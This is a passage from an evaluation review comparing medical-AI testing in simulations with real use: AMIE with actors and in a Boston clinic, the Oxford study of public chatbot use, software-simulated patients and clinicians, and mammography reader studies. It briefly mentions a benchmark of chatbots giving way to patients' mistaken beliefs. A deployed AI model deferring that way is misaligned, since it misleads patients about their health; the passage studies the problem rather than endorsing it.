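The handicap explains the empathy ratings better than it explains the gap in diagnostic accuracy. The actors wrote similar amounts to AMIE and to the doctors. When the researchers had AMIE produce diagnoses from the doctors' conversations, its lists were about as accurate as those from its own conversations, and more accurate than the doctors' lists. So the doctors had obtained the facts they needed but used them less well in diagnosis.

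An automated scorer judged the lists in that comparison, although its results generally agreed with the specialists'. The comparison also cannot show what the doctors would have learned by seeing the patient. Neither AMIE nor a doctor at a keyboard can see that someone is breathless or in pain.

### Three visits instead of one

Most care continues after diagnosis, so the next large study tested follow-up. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 scenarios, each with three visits. At the second and third visits, the actor reported how the treatment had worked, and new test results were available. The study compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors in Canada and India. The table gives the share of cases in which the specialists gave a favourable rating.

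| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall: AMIE / doctors | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Tests described precisely enough: AMIE / doctors | 98% / 87% | 99% / 82% | 98% / 82% |
| Treatments described precisely enough: AMIE / doctors | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Specialists and actors also rated AMIE and the doctors on broader skills, such as weighing a patient's preferences or adjusting the plan over time. On a typical measure, AMIE was rated higher in 47% of cases, the doctors were rated higher in 7%, and about half were ties.

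AMIE and the doctors differed most in how precisely their plans described treatments, but this gap probably exaggerates the difference in skill. A precise plan names the drug, the dose and how long to take it. The doctors typed their plans into an empty box, whereas at work they would order the drug through software that often fills in a standard dose, and a pharmacist might check the order. A doctor who wrote "start an antibiotic" in the questionnaire would have to be more specific before a real patient could get one.

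The guidelines gave AMIE another advantage. The scenarios followed British guidance, which doctors in Canada and India may not use every day, and some ratings depended on whether the plan cited a guideline explicitly. The doctors had access to the same 627 documents as AMIE and could read them for as long as they liked after a chat. But Google had built AMIE to search and cite them, which few doctors do when they write a plan.

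Some features of the study helped the doctors. The visits were a day or two apart, although in the scenario weeks or months had passed. The screen also showed the earlier conversations. A doctor in a busy practice would remember less and have to look up the rest in the patient's record.

Liévin and colleagues also ran a written test of 600 multiple-choice questions about drugs. When both could consult reference information, AMIE answered 58% of the harder questions correctly and doctors answered 48%. Their scores on the easier questions did not differ significantly.

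Other researchers have tested AMIE as an assistant to doctors. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* cites an experiment in which general cardiologists used AMIE on difficult heart cases, and their plans improved in 64% of cases and got worse in 3%. A simulated study took the opposite approach to safety from the Boston clinic's. AMIE only collected the history from the patient, then sent its diagnosis and plan to a supervising doctor, who decided what to tell the patient.

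### Chats with patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE's first test in a clinic. The test ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for it. The researchers released a preprint in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October.

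The patients had booked an urgent care visit, which at this clinic means a prompt appointment for a new problem that is not an emergency. Up to five days beforehand, they chatted with AMIE from a computer at home. AMIE took a history, summarised it for the patient to correct, and then gave possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received a transcript and a summary. AMIE also generated a plan for tests and treatment, which the researchers withheld from the patient and the doctor and kept for later comparison.

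The preprint reports 100 patients and accounts of the published version report 98, but both describe the same group. One hundred people completed the chat, and two then missed the appointment. One had recovered. The other was outside Massachusetts when a video appointment was due, and state law required the clinic to cancel it. The preprint already left these two out of its main analysis because there was no doctor's assessment to compare with AMIE's. The safety results therefore cover 100 chats, and the diagnostic results cover 98 patients.

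Another 14 people started but did not finish. Seven had technical problems or deviated from the study's procedure, five encountered a system failure, and two turned out to have a problem that the study excluded.

The participants were a selected group. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by telephone to take part. They had to speak English as their main language. They also had to own a laptop or desktop, because the supervision did not work on a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but only 39% of participants were 50 or older.

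### What the supervisors stopped and what they corrected

A supervising doctor watched every chat live over a video call with screen sharing, keeping their own camera and microphone off. The doctor had to stop the chat if the patient was at risk of harming themselves or someone else, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After the chat, the doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

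The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats. By a standard calculation, the true rate of stopped chats could still be as high as about 3 in 100. The lack of stops is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a supervisor who noticed a mistake could wait and correct it a few minutes later.

The preprint describes three occasions when supervisors stepped in without stopping the chat. One supervisor asked more questions to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained which symptoms should send the patient to an emergency department. In the third case, a supervisor stepped in after AMIE mistook the date of a past operation for a future one.

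The published version has a higher count. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one invented statement by AMIE and five chats in which clinical information was added. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says doctors corrected or added to up to six chats, or about 6%. If that rate held for all 1,452 urgent visits, nearly 90 patients would have needed a correction or an addition, and without a supervisor, someone else would have had to notice the error or omission.

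One doctor later rated a chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious. This kind of harm is hard to detect in tests with actors, who know they do not have the disease.

Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study cannot show how safe the chats would be without such close supervision. A qualified doctor had to watch each conversation from start to finish, so the arrangement cannot have saved the clinic any doctors' time overall.

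Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. For example, Brodeur and colleagues suggest that patients were less likely to challenge AMIE with something they had read online, and such challenges can lead a chatbot to give unsafe answers.

### Accurate lists, but less practical plans

Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's first suggestion matched it, exactly or very closely, in 55 of the 98 cases (56%). A match was among the first three suggestions in 75% of cases and among the first seven in 90%.

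These figures are encouraging for a chatbot that could not examine patients or read their records. But in 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, which was largely the judgment of a doctor who had usually been sent AMIE's list beforehand. If the list influenced the doctor, AMIE was being marked partly against its own suggestions. Its accuracy was somewhat higher in these 52 cases, which may be due to that influence or to the cases being simpler. It was still high in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed.

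The study gives no matching accuracy figure for the clinic's doctors. Eight other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those in the patients' notes, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the clinic doctors' plans more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

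The lack of a significant difference does not show that quality was equal. The p-value for appropriateness was 0.1 after correcting for testing five ratings at once. It would have been about 0.02 without the correction, so there may well have been a difference that 98 cases were too few to establish.

The blinding was also weaker than it seems. Brodeur and colleagues report that the raters correctly guessed which answers came from AMIE in 59% of cases. But they made a guess in only 84% of cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

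*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) attributes the less practical plans to missing information. A doctor who has listened to a patient's chest can skip an X-ray that AMIE would need to recommend, and knows which tests the clinic can arrange easily. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but the earlier simulations may have contributed too, because nobody in a simulation pays for medical tests or takes a day off work to have them. The specialists' main ratings of plans in the three-visit study covered errors, precision and guidelines, but not cost. The closest measure was whether a plan avoided inappropriate tests, and on that AMIE did no better than the doctors at the third visit (88%, compared with 90%).

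### Comparing the stages

| Measure | With patient actors | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | AMIE more accurate than doctors | No significant difference in rated quality |
| Plans: appropriate | AMIE clearly ahead | No significant difference |
| Plans: practical and cost-effective | Not among the main ratings of plans | Doctors ahead |
| Conversation, rated by doctors | AMIE ahead on nearly every measure | Mostly favourable, with no human chats for comparison |
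| Conversation, rated by actors or patients | AMIE ahead on nearly every measure | Mostly favourable, but lower than the actors' ratings |

AMIE's skill at medical conversation carried over best from simulation to the clinic. Doctors who read the clinic transcripts rated them more highly than specialists had rated the earlier simulated ones, though the clinic used a newer model. Patients mostly found AMIE polite and good at listening and explaining.

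Patients consistently rated AMIE lower on trust than actors had. Fewer than half felt confident that it would keep their information confidential, or found it honest and trustworthy. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect a basic limitation of testing with actors. An actor reveals an invented history and has nothing to lose if it leaks, so actors' trust ratings seem unlikely to predict those of patients.

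AMIE's lead over doctors in diagnosis and planning disappeared in the clinic, but this does not prove that the simulations had exaggerated it, because nearly everything else had changed too, including the model. The first study used PaLM 2, an older Google model, and the three-visit study used Gemini 1.5 Flash. The clinic study began with Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special medical training, and switched halfway to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. Newer models should have increased AMIE's lead, so the doctors or the method of comparison are more likely to explain why it disappeared.

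The doctors were in a much stronger position than before because they could examine patients, read their records and talk to them normally. They also had AMIE's transcript when it reached them in time. In 16 of the 60 questionnaires they returned, doctors reported having had no chance to read it. In the other 44, they found it helpful for preparing in 33 (75%) and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. The clinic study therefore compared AMIE alone with doctors who often had its help. If that help made the doctors better, it would by itself reduce AMIE's lead over them.

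The researchers also cut the longer list of diagnoses in each case, usually AMIE's, to match the shorter one, so that length would not reveal the source. They took the doctors' plans from ordinary medical notes, which doctors write for colleagues, not examiners.

A closer comparison would have actors play the 98 patients for the same version of AMIE, with doctors who consult by video and can see the record. Google has taken a step in this direction with a study of AMIE in simulated video consultations, which Palepu (2026) announced in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*.

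Some of the most practical findings would have been hard to get from actors. Patients struggled with logins and screen-sharing permissions, and older people with long lists of medicines typed slowly. Some transcripts arrived too late, partly because staff had to send them by email. Several doctors disliked getting transcripts outside their usual preparation time because they then had to review the same patient twice.

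The title of Google's notice of the *Lancet* publication, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), goes further than the study's evidence. In interviews, some doctors described building rapport faster with patients who had organised their thoughts beforehand. But the study had no comparison group of patients who saw the same doctors without AMIE, and its participants had volunteered to try a chatbot.

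### How the simulations set limits on live use

The clinic study excluded people who had booked about a mental-health problem, because the earlier simulated studies had not tested AMIE on psychiatric complaints. This was a sensible precaution, and it shows that the choice of simulated cases can determine which patients take part in the first live study. It also means that complaints left out of the simulations can go untested in patients. The absence of safety stops in the clinic study doesn't show how AMIE would respond to someone who is suicidal.

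The exclusion missed one patient, who had booked for another reason but wanted to discuss a mental-health problem. This came out only during the chat. One in 114 is a low rate, but a clinic that used AMIE routinely would see such patients regularly and could not rely on the booking form to screen them out.

The simulated scenarios with actors had covered obstetrics and gynaecology, but the hospital's ethics board still required the researchers to exclude pregnant patients from the clinic study. The study also could not test whether AMIE recognises an emergency, because clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere.

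### The planned nationwide trial

In February 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger study with Included Health, a US company that provides care online. The study is to recruit consenting patients across the country and randomly assign them to AI-supported or usual care, which would supply the comparison group that the Boston study lacked. It would also include a wider range of places and conditions.

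When the study was announced, it still needed approval from an ethics board. As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have published a start date, a number of participants or any results. The announcement does not specify which version of the AI patients will use or how closely doctors will supervise it. If the trial drops the live supervisor, the Boston results will be a poor guide to its safety, because every patient there spoke to a doctor immediately after the chat.

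## Members of the public using chatbots, and software that stands in for them

In the Boston clinic, AMIE asked the questions and a doctor spoke to every patient straight afterwards. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a headache at home usually has neither protection, and has to decide which symptoms to mention and whether to act on the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers then repeated the experiment with software playing the people, a cheap and increasingly common way of testing medical AI, which allows a direct comparison between simulated and real users.

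### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Each scenario described the person's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details. The doctors revised the text until they all agreed on the right level of care from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

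Participants joined through the online platform Prolific between August and October 2024. Each imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. An answer counted as correct if at least one of the conditions was on the doctors' combined list. The researchers randomly gave participants a chatbot running GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

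The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Person using the model names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person using the model chooses it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

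People without a chatbot were better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which would put their success rate at no more than about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right care. Participants overall chose it 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

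People's difficulty getting correct answers out of the models explains their mistakes in naming conditions much better than their mistakes in choosing care. The models' own advice was a large part of the problem with choosing care, since the models alone were right only 56% of the time on average. Llama 3 alone did not choose significantly better than the people who used it. For someone with a bleed around the brain, getting to hospital matters more than knowing what the condition is called.

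The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between models and people in naming conditions. It does not penalize wrong answers, so a model that lists five conditions has more chances of a match than participants, who listed 1.33 on average. This affects the comparison between chatbot users and the control group less.

Participants who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes.

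### Where the information was lost

The chat records show roughly where the right answer was lost. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases when chatting with participants, depending on the model. Participants then named one in under 34.5% of cases. So roughly half or more of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition did not include one in their answer. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet the people using it did no better than people using the other models.

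The first loss happened partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen chats, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those participants added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine did not. The problem was clearly common, though 30 chats are too few for a precise rate, and the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was or how often it came. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), the chatbot suggested indigestion.

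The models also made mistakes. In two chats, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused its response on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one chat, the model gave an incomplete US telephone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK.

In the best-known example, two people given the scenario about a bleed around the brain both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain or discomfort from light. GPT-4o advised the first to rest in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. Only the second person wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, and a sudden, severe headache is the classic warning sign of such a bleed. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency because the messages were so similar, but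 a doctor would also have treated them differently at first. Unlike GPT-4o, though, a doctor would have asked the first person how the headache started, and would in any case have worried about meningitis, which can cause all three symptoms.

The second loss came after the models had answered. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and 34% of those suggestions were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that participants finally named. Participants were therefore only slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones than if they had picked at random.

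Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A few used the chatbot well. One held back a symptom and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions, and another, given the kidney stone scenario, steered Llama 3 away from a misreading and reached the right answer.

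### A language model in the patient's place

Experiments with people are slow, and developers release new models every few months. Many researchers therefore have one language model play the patient while another gives the advice. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, to use everyday words, to keep its messages short and not to invent symptoms. It then chatted with one of the three models and answered the same two questions as the human participants. The researchers ran each combination of scenario and model ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

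| | Relevant condition | Right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced some of the loss. Accuracy in naming conditions fell by 34 points when a simulated patient had to pass on the symptoms, compared with at least 60 points when a person did. The simulation showed no loss of accuracy in the choice of care.

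The simulation overstated the average and was also poor at showing which scenarios people find hard, which would have helped developers decide what to fix even with the average too high. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the ten simulated patients all chose the right care or all chose the wrong care, whereas people given the same scenario varied much more.

To measure how well the simulation predicted people's results, the researchers fitted a straight line for each model across the ten scenarios:

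people's score = constant + slope × simulated patients' score

A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points harder for simulated patients was also 10 points harder for people. For choosing care, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not predict which scenarios people would fail.

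The results for the choice of care are a little better than they look. When nearly all the simulated scores are 0 or 100 and people's scores lie in between, the slope has to be well below 1 even if the simulation ranks the scenarios perfectly. A slope of 0.33 means that people did about 33 points better on scenarios that simulated patients always got right than on those they always got wrong, so the simulated scores were somewhat informative. The estimates are also imprecise, because each rests on ten scenarios. The margins of error for naming conditions range from ±0.29 to ±0.51, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The experiment shows that this simulation was an unreliable guide, but the experiment was too small to show that the simulation was worthless.

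Exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do with the models. The researchers tested the models on 236 multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, chosen to match the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while people using that model scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

### Why simulated patients are too easy

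Bean and colleagues did not test why their simulated patients did better than people, but two reasons are likely. Telling GPT-4o that it has no medical knowledge does not remove that knowledge, so when the other model suggests indigestion, stress and gallstones, GPT-4o is better able than most people to pick gallstones. GPT-4o also played every patient, so the 300 conversations had far less variety than those of 1,298 people with different habits and educations.

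Simulated users also tend to give more complete information than people do. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, with an AI agent. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The simulated customers gave all their details early, seldom seemed unsure and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for how closely its behaviour and ratings matched those of the human participants, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

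The gap could well be wider in medicine, because a patient may not know that it matters whether a headache came on suddenly, whereas a customer knows which flight they want to change. Zhou and colleagues also found that more capable models did not consistently simulate customers more realistically, so replacing GPT-4o with a newer model would not necessarily make a simulated patient more realistic.

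### Software patients in other tests

The best-known test of this kind is *AgentClinic*, a benchmark covering nine medical specialties and seven languages. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* describes it as an adaptation of exams that use patient actors, with four pieces of software filling the roles. The model under test plays the doctor, while one of the others plays the patient, one supplies test results and one acts as moderator. The doctor has up to 20 turns to ask questions and order tests before it must give a diagnosis. The cases come from exam questions, hospital records and a medical journal's picture puzzles.

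AgentClinic is harder than an exam. When models had to gather the facts themselves, their accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of their score on the same questions in multiple-choice form. This makes it useful for finding models that cannot conduct an interview. Clinicians also assessed the simulations in a reader study. They can judge whether a conversation is believable, but that does not establish that a real patient would have left out the same facts or taken in the doctor's advice correctly. AgentClinic scores the software doctor's diagnosis, so it does not measure the second loss in the Oxford experiment, between the chatbot's answer and the person's conclusion.

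*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared software patients with transcripts of actors playing patients with breathing problems. The software came close to the actors in medical content but differed in conversational style and emotional expression. The measurements were automatic, and nobody checked them against the judgment of clinicians or people who train actors. The actors were also performing a script, so software that matched them perfectly might still not behave like a frightened person at home.

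A simulated patient has an advantage over a person because it can behave the same way with every model. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) uses this to test whether models give way to patients who hold a firm belief about their illness. One model plays the patient for nine others, with the same personality and belief each time, so differences in the results come from the models giving the advice. This consistency may matter more than realism when ranking models on one specific fault. The ranking could still change with human patients if some models handle vague or incomplete messages better than others.

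### Software clinicians and simulated hospitals

Researchers have also simulated the clinician who receives an AI's advice. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) built a test system for software that rates depression and post-traumatic stress from recorded interviews. A simulated psychologist sees each rating and accepts it, raises it, lowers it or defers the decision. The researchers used 276 interviews to simulate 480,000 decisions under different screen designs and policies. Their main finding was that asking the simulated psychologist to confirm before overruling the AI raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points.

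That finding comes from a rule in the program. The simulated psychologist chooses at random, using probabilities the researchers set. If it picks an override whose probability is below a threshold, the program changes the choice to acceptance. The threshold represents the extra click. Suppose a simulated psychologist would accept a rating 70% of the time and lower it 30% of the time. With a threshold of 40%, the program changes every reduction to an acceptance. The size of the effect therefore depends on the numbers the researchers entered, which were not based on any psychologist's behaviour.

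The paper also reports that 95% of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, and concludes that the extra click does not slow clinicians down. But this is the speed of a program pressing a button, and a psychologist could not read the screen that quickly.

Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated psychologists are simple and recommend adjusting them to match a small group of real clinicians before drawing practical conclusions. Until then, SimClinician is mainly useful for checking the software itself. The program operates the same buttons a user would, so running it can reveal a broken button or a decision missing from the log before any clinician takes part in the study.

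Simulating a hospital's workflow requires fewer assumptions about how people think. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Dorosan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which virtual patients arrive, wait, and use staff time and beds. These models can show that an accurate tool would achieve little because the hospital could not act on its results. If a tool correctly flags 40 patients a day but the nurses can see only 25, the other 15 do not benefit. Dorosan and colleagues had found 21 such studies by April 2024 for a planned review. A workflow model still needs a figure for how often staff will follow the tool's advice, and experiments with people are one of the few ways to get it.

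### Old models and imagined symptoms

The usual objection to the Oxford study is that it tested outdated models. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are far behind today's models. According to The Star, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company had withdrawn the tested model and that its current ones are significantly better at health questions.

This matters more for some failures than for others. The old models chose the right care only about half the time, so better medical judgment could improve their advice a great deal. When they had the full scenario, they already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more knowledge could hardly help there. Any improvement would have to come from asking users about symptoms they left out and presenting the answer more clearly. Newer chatbots may do this too. According to OpenAI's own data, current ChatGPT models are about six times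 as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, argued that chatbots should ask such questions, as doctors do.

In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP from the research team responds to the objection by writing that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but does not name any of those studies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tests a newer product on 60 vignettes with four levels of urgency, but it gives the vignettes directly to the chatbot, so it cannot show whether people now get more out of the conversation. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford experiment with members of the public using current models.

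A new version would also need a different control group. In 2024, few search results came with an AI summary at the top. Someone who searches for their symptoms online today may read a language model's answer without choosing to.

The other objection would apply even with the latest models. Ethan Goh of Stanford, who led the trial of GPT-4 on written diagnostic cases, pointed out that participants asked about made-up scenarios and might behave differently when worried about their own health. The Oxford study shows that tests with people give different results from tests with software, but because it used vignettes, it doesn't show how people behave when they are ill.

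People who are ill might do better or worse with a chatbot than these participants did. Participants had the symptoms in front of them, in words that doctors had chosen, while an ill person has to notice and describe them. But an ill person can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse after a meal. A participant can only guess or say they don't know, so scenarios may understate the value of a chatbot that asks good questions. Participants were also paid £2.25, while a person in pain has a stronger reason to keep going, or to panic and call an ambulance.

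Bean and colleagues used scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and recommend more realistic tests once chatbots do well on scenarios. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* quotes Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, as saying that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. The advice to rest in a dark room shows that it can be. But chatbot users chose the right care about as often as people who searched the internet, so the study does not show that chatbots led people to worse choices than their usual sources did.

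### People describing their own symptoms

The closest evidence from people with real symptoms comes from a Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invited users of the Fitbit health app to describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and 13,917 did so between June 2025 and April 2026. They randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the chatbot. The basic version had no instructions except to keep to health topics, so the user led the conversation. The other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, using either the standard questions medical students learn or questions the model chose.

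All four gave significantly more accurate lists than the basic version, by about 28% on average. This supports the view that people leave out important symptoms unless asked, and suggests that the first loss in the Oxford experiment can be partly fixed. The standard questions worked about as well as the model's own.

The accuracy figures come from the 1,228 participants (about 9%) who reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other health professional. The researchers could not confirm those diagnoses. Some participants may have had theirs before the chat, and a person who already knows they have gallstones will probably mention the pain typical of gallstones. Doctors who read the same chats made less accurate lists than the software, but they could not ask questions of their own.

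Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what participants believed or did after reading it. They counted a chat as a success if the right diagnosis was anywhere in the top five. The Oxford participants had trouble picking the right condition from an average of about two conditions.

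## Reading mammograms with computer help, in the laboratory and in the clinic

Few of the chatbot experiments have a counterpart in live use, but breast screening has more than twenty years of results from both the laboratory and the clinic. Radiologists were among the first doctors to get computer help. Screening programmes offer healthy women a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every year or two. A radiologist then decides whether it looks normal or the woman should be recalled for more tests. According to Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, about seven women in every 1,000 have breast cancer.

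### How a reader study works

In a typical reader study of mammograms, several radiologists read the whole set of old images twice, once with the computer's help and once without, often some weeks apart so that they forget the images. Each time, they say whether they would recall the woman. The researchers calculate two numbers:

sensitivity = women with cancer who are recalled ÷ all women with cancer

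specificity = healthy women who are not recalled ÷ all healthy women

A radiologist can raise sensitivity by recalling more women, but specificity then falls. To tell whether radiologists are reading better or just recalling more women, researchers often also ask them to score how suspicious each mammogram looks. They then calculate how often a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. This measure, called the area under the curve, is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect reading.

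An enriched case set saves reading time. Without enrichment, at seven cancers per 1,000 women, a set with 100 cancers would need about 14,300 mammograms. A radiologist reading 50 an hour would need 286 hours to read them without the computer and another 286 to read them with it. An enriched set of 100 cancers and 200 normal mammograms would take six hours each time.

### The same radiologists in both places

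David Gur and colleagues tested how well such a study reflects ordinary work. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists read an enriched set that included mammograms they had read in the clinic and others that none of them had seen. The researchers compared the radiologists' recommendations in the experiment with the original clinical ones.

On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another (p < 0.01). A laboratory study of this group would therefore have underestimated their skill and exaggerated the gap between the best and the worst. This matters for testing software because a tool can help radiologists more when they are reading below their usual standard.

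One likely cause is that laboratory readings don't affect patients. A missed cancer harms nobody and a false alarm doesn't send a woman for a biopsy, so some radiologists may look less carefully. At work, radiologists also find out what happened to the women they recalled, and a programme may question someone who recalls far more than their colleagues. Without these checks, each radiologist in an experiment can settle on their own idea of what is suspicious enough to recall, which would increase the spread.

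The other cause is that disease is far more common in the test than in screening. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as common in mammograms with cancer as in normal ones. The chance that this woman has cancer depends on how common cancer was to begin with:

odds of cancer after seeing the shadow = odds before × 3

In a set with 100 cancers and 200 normal mammograms, tripling the odds of cancer raises them from 1:2 to 3:2, a 60% chance. In screening, it raises them from 7:993 to 21:993, a chance of about 2%. The table also shows the results if a radiologist recalls 85% of women with cancer and 10% of healthy women in both settings.

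| | Enriched case set | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 100 of 300 | 7 of 1,000 |
| Chance of cancer after seeing the shadow | 60% | 2% |
| Healthy women recalled for each cancer found | 0.2 | 17 |

A radiologist who kept to the laboratory standard in the clinic would recall 993 healthy women out of every 10,000 women screened and find about 60 of the 70 cancers. With a stricter standard, the same radiologist might recall 2% of healthy women and 75% of those with cancer, finding seven fewer cancers but raising about 800 fewer false alarms. A sensible radiologist will therefore use a stricter standard in the clinic than in the laboratory, even though their skill is the same in both.

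Prevalence cannot fully explain the result of Gur and colleagues, though. A stricter standard trades one kind of mistake for another, but these radiologists did better overall in the clinic. Another possible explanation is that radiologists had less information in the test. Soh and colleagues point out that in some earlier comparisons, radiologists had computer prompts or additional images in the clinic but not in the test.

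Their own study removed that difference and got a more reassuring result. Ten expert readers from the screening service in New South Wales, Australia, each reread 200 mammograms they had reported during the previous five years. On a scale from 0 to 1, their test decisions agreed with their original ones at 0.72 to 0.73 when they could see the women's earlier mammograms, as they would at work, and at 0.69 when they could not. Perfect agreement was unlikely, because five other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions reached only 0.77 between their two readings.

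Soh and colleagues also found signs that the test inflated sensitivity, the opposite of what the American radiologists' results suggest. Their choice of cases alone could have produced this. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50% before the test. Readers who had missed a few cancers through momentary inattention would probably do better the second time. A reader's test and clinical results are therefore hard to compare, even when the images are the same.

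### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The US regulator approved it for breast screening in 1998. The case for it was strong, because radiologists overlook cancers they could have seen. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite studies showing that about 20–30% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds, had already looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

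In early tests on old mammograms, the software marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked. Later reader studies gave mixed results. The Radiological Society of North America notes in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that several studies found computer-aided detection (CAD) could make radiologists perform worse. By then, many American clinics were already using it.

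Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 sites between 1998 and 2002, according to NEJM Clinician. Seven of the sites introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) during that period, and their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that the biopsy rate rose by 19.7% and the cancer detection rate did not change.

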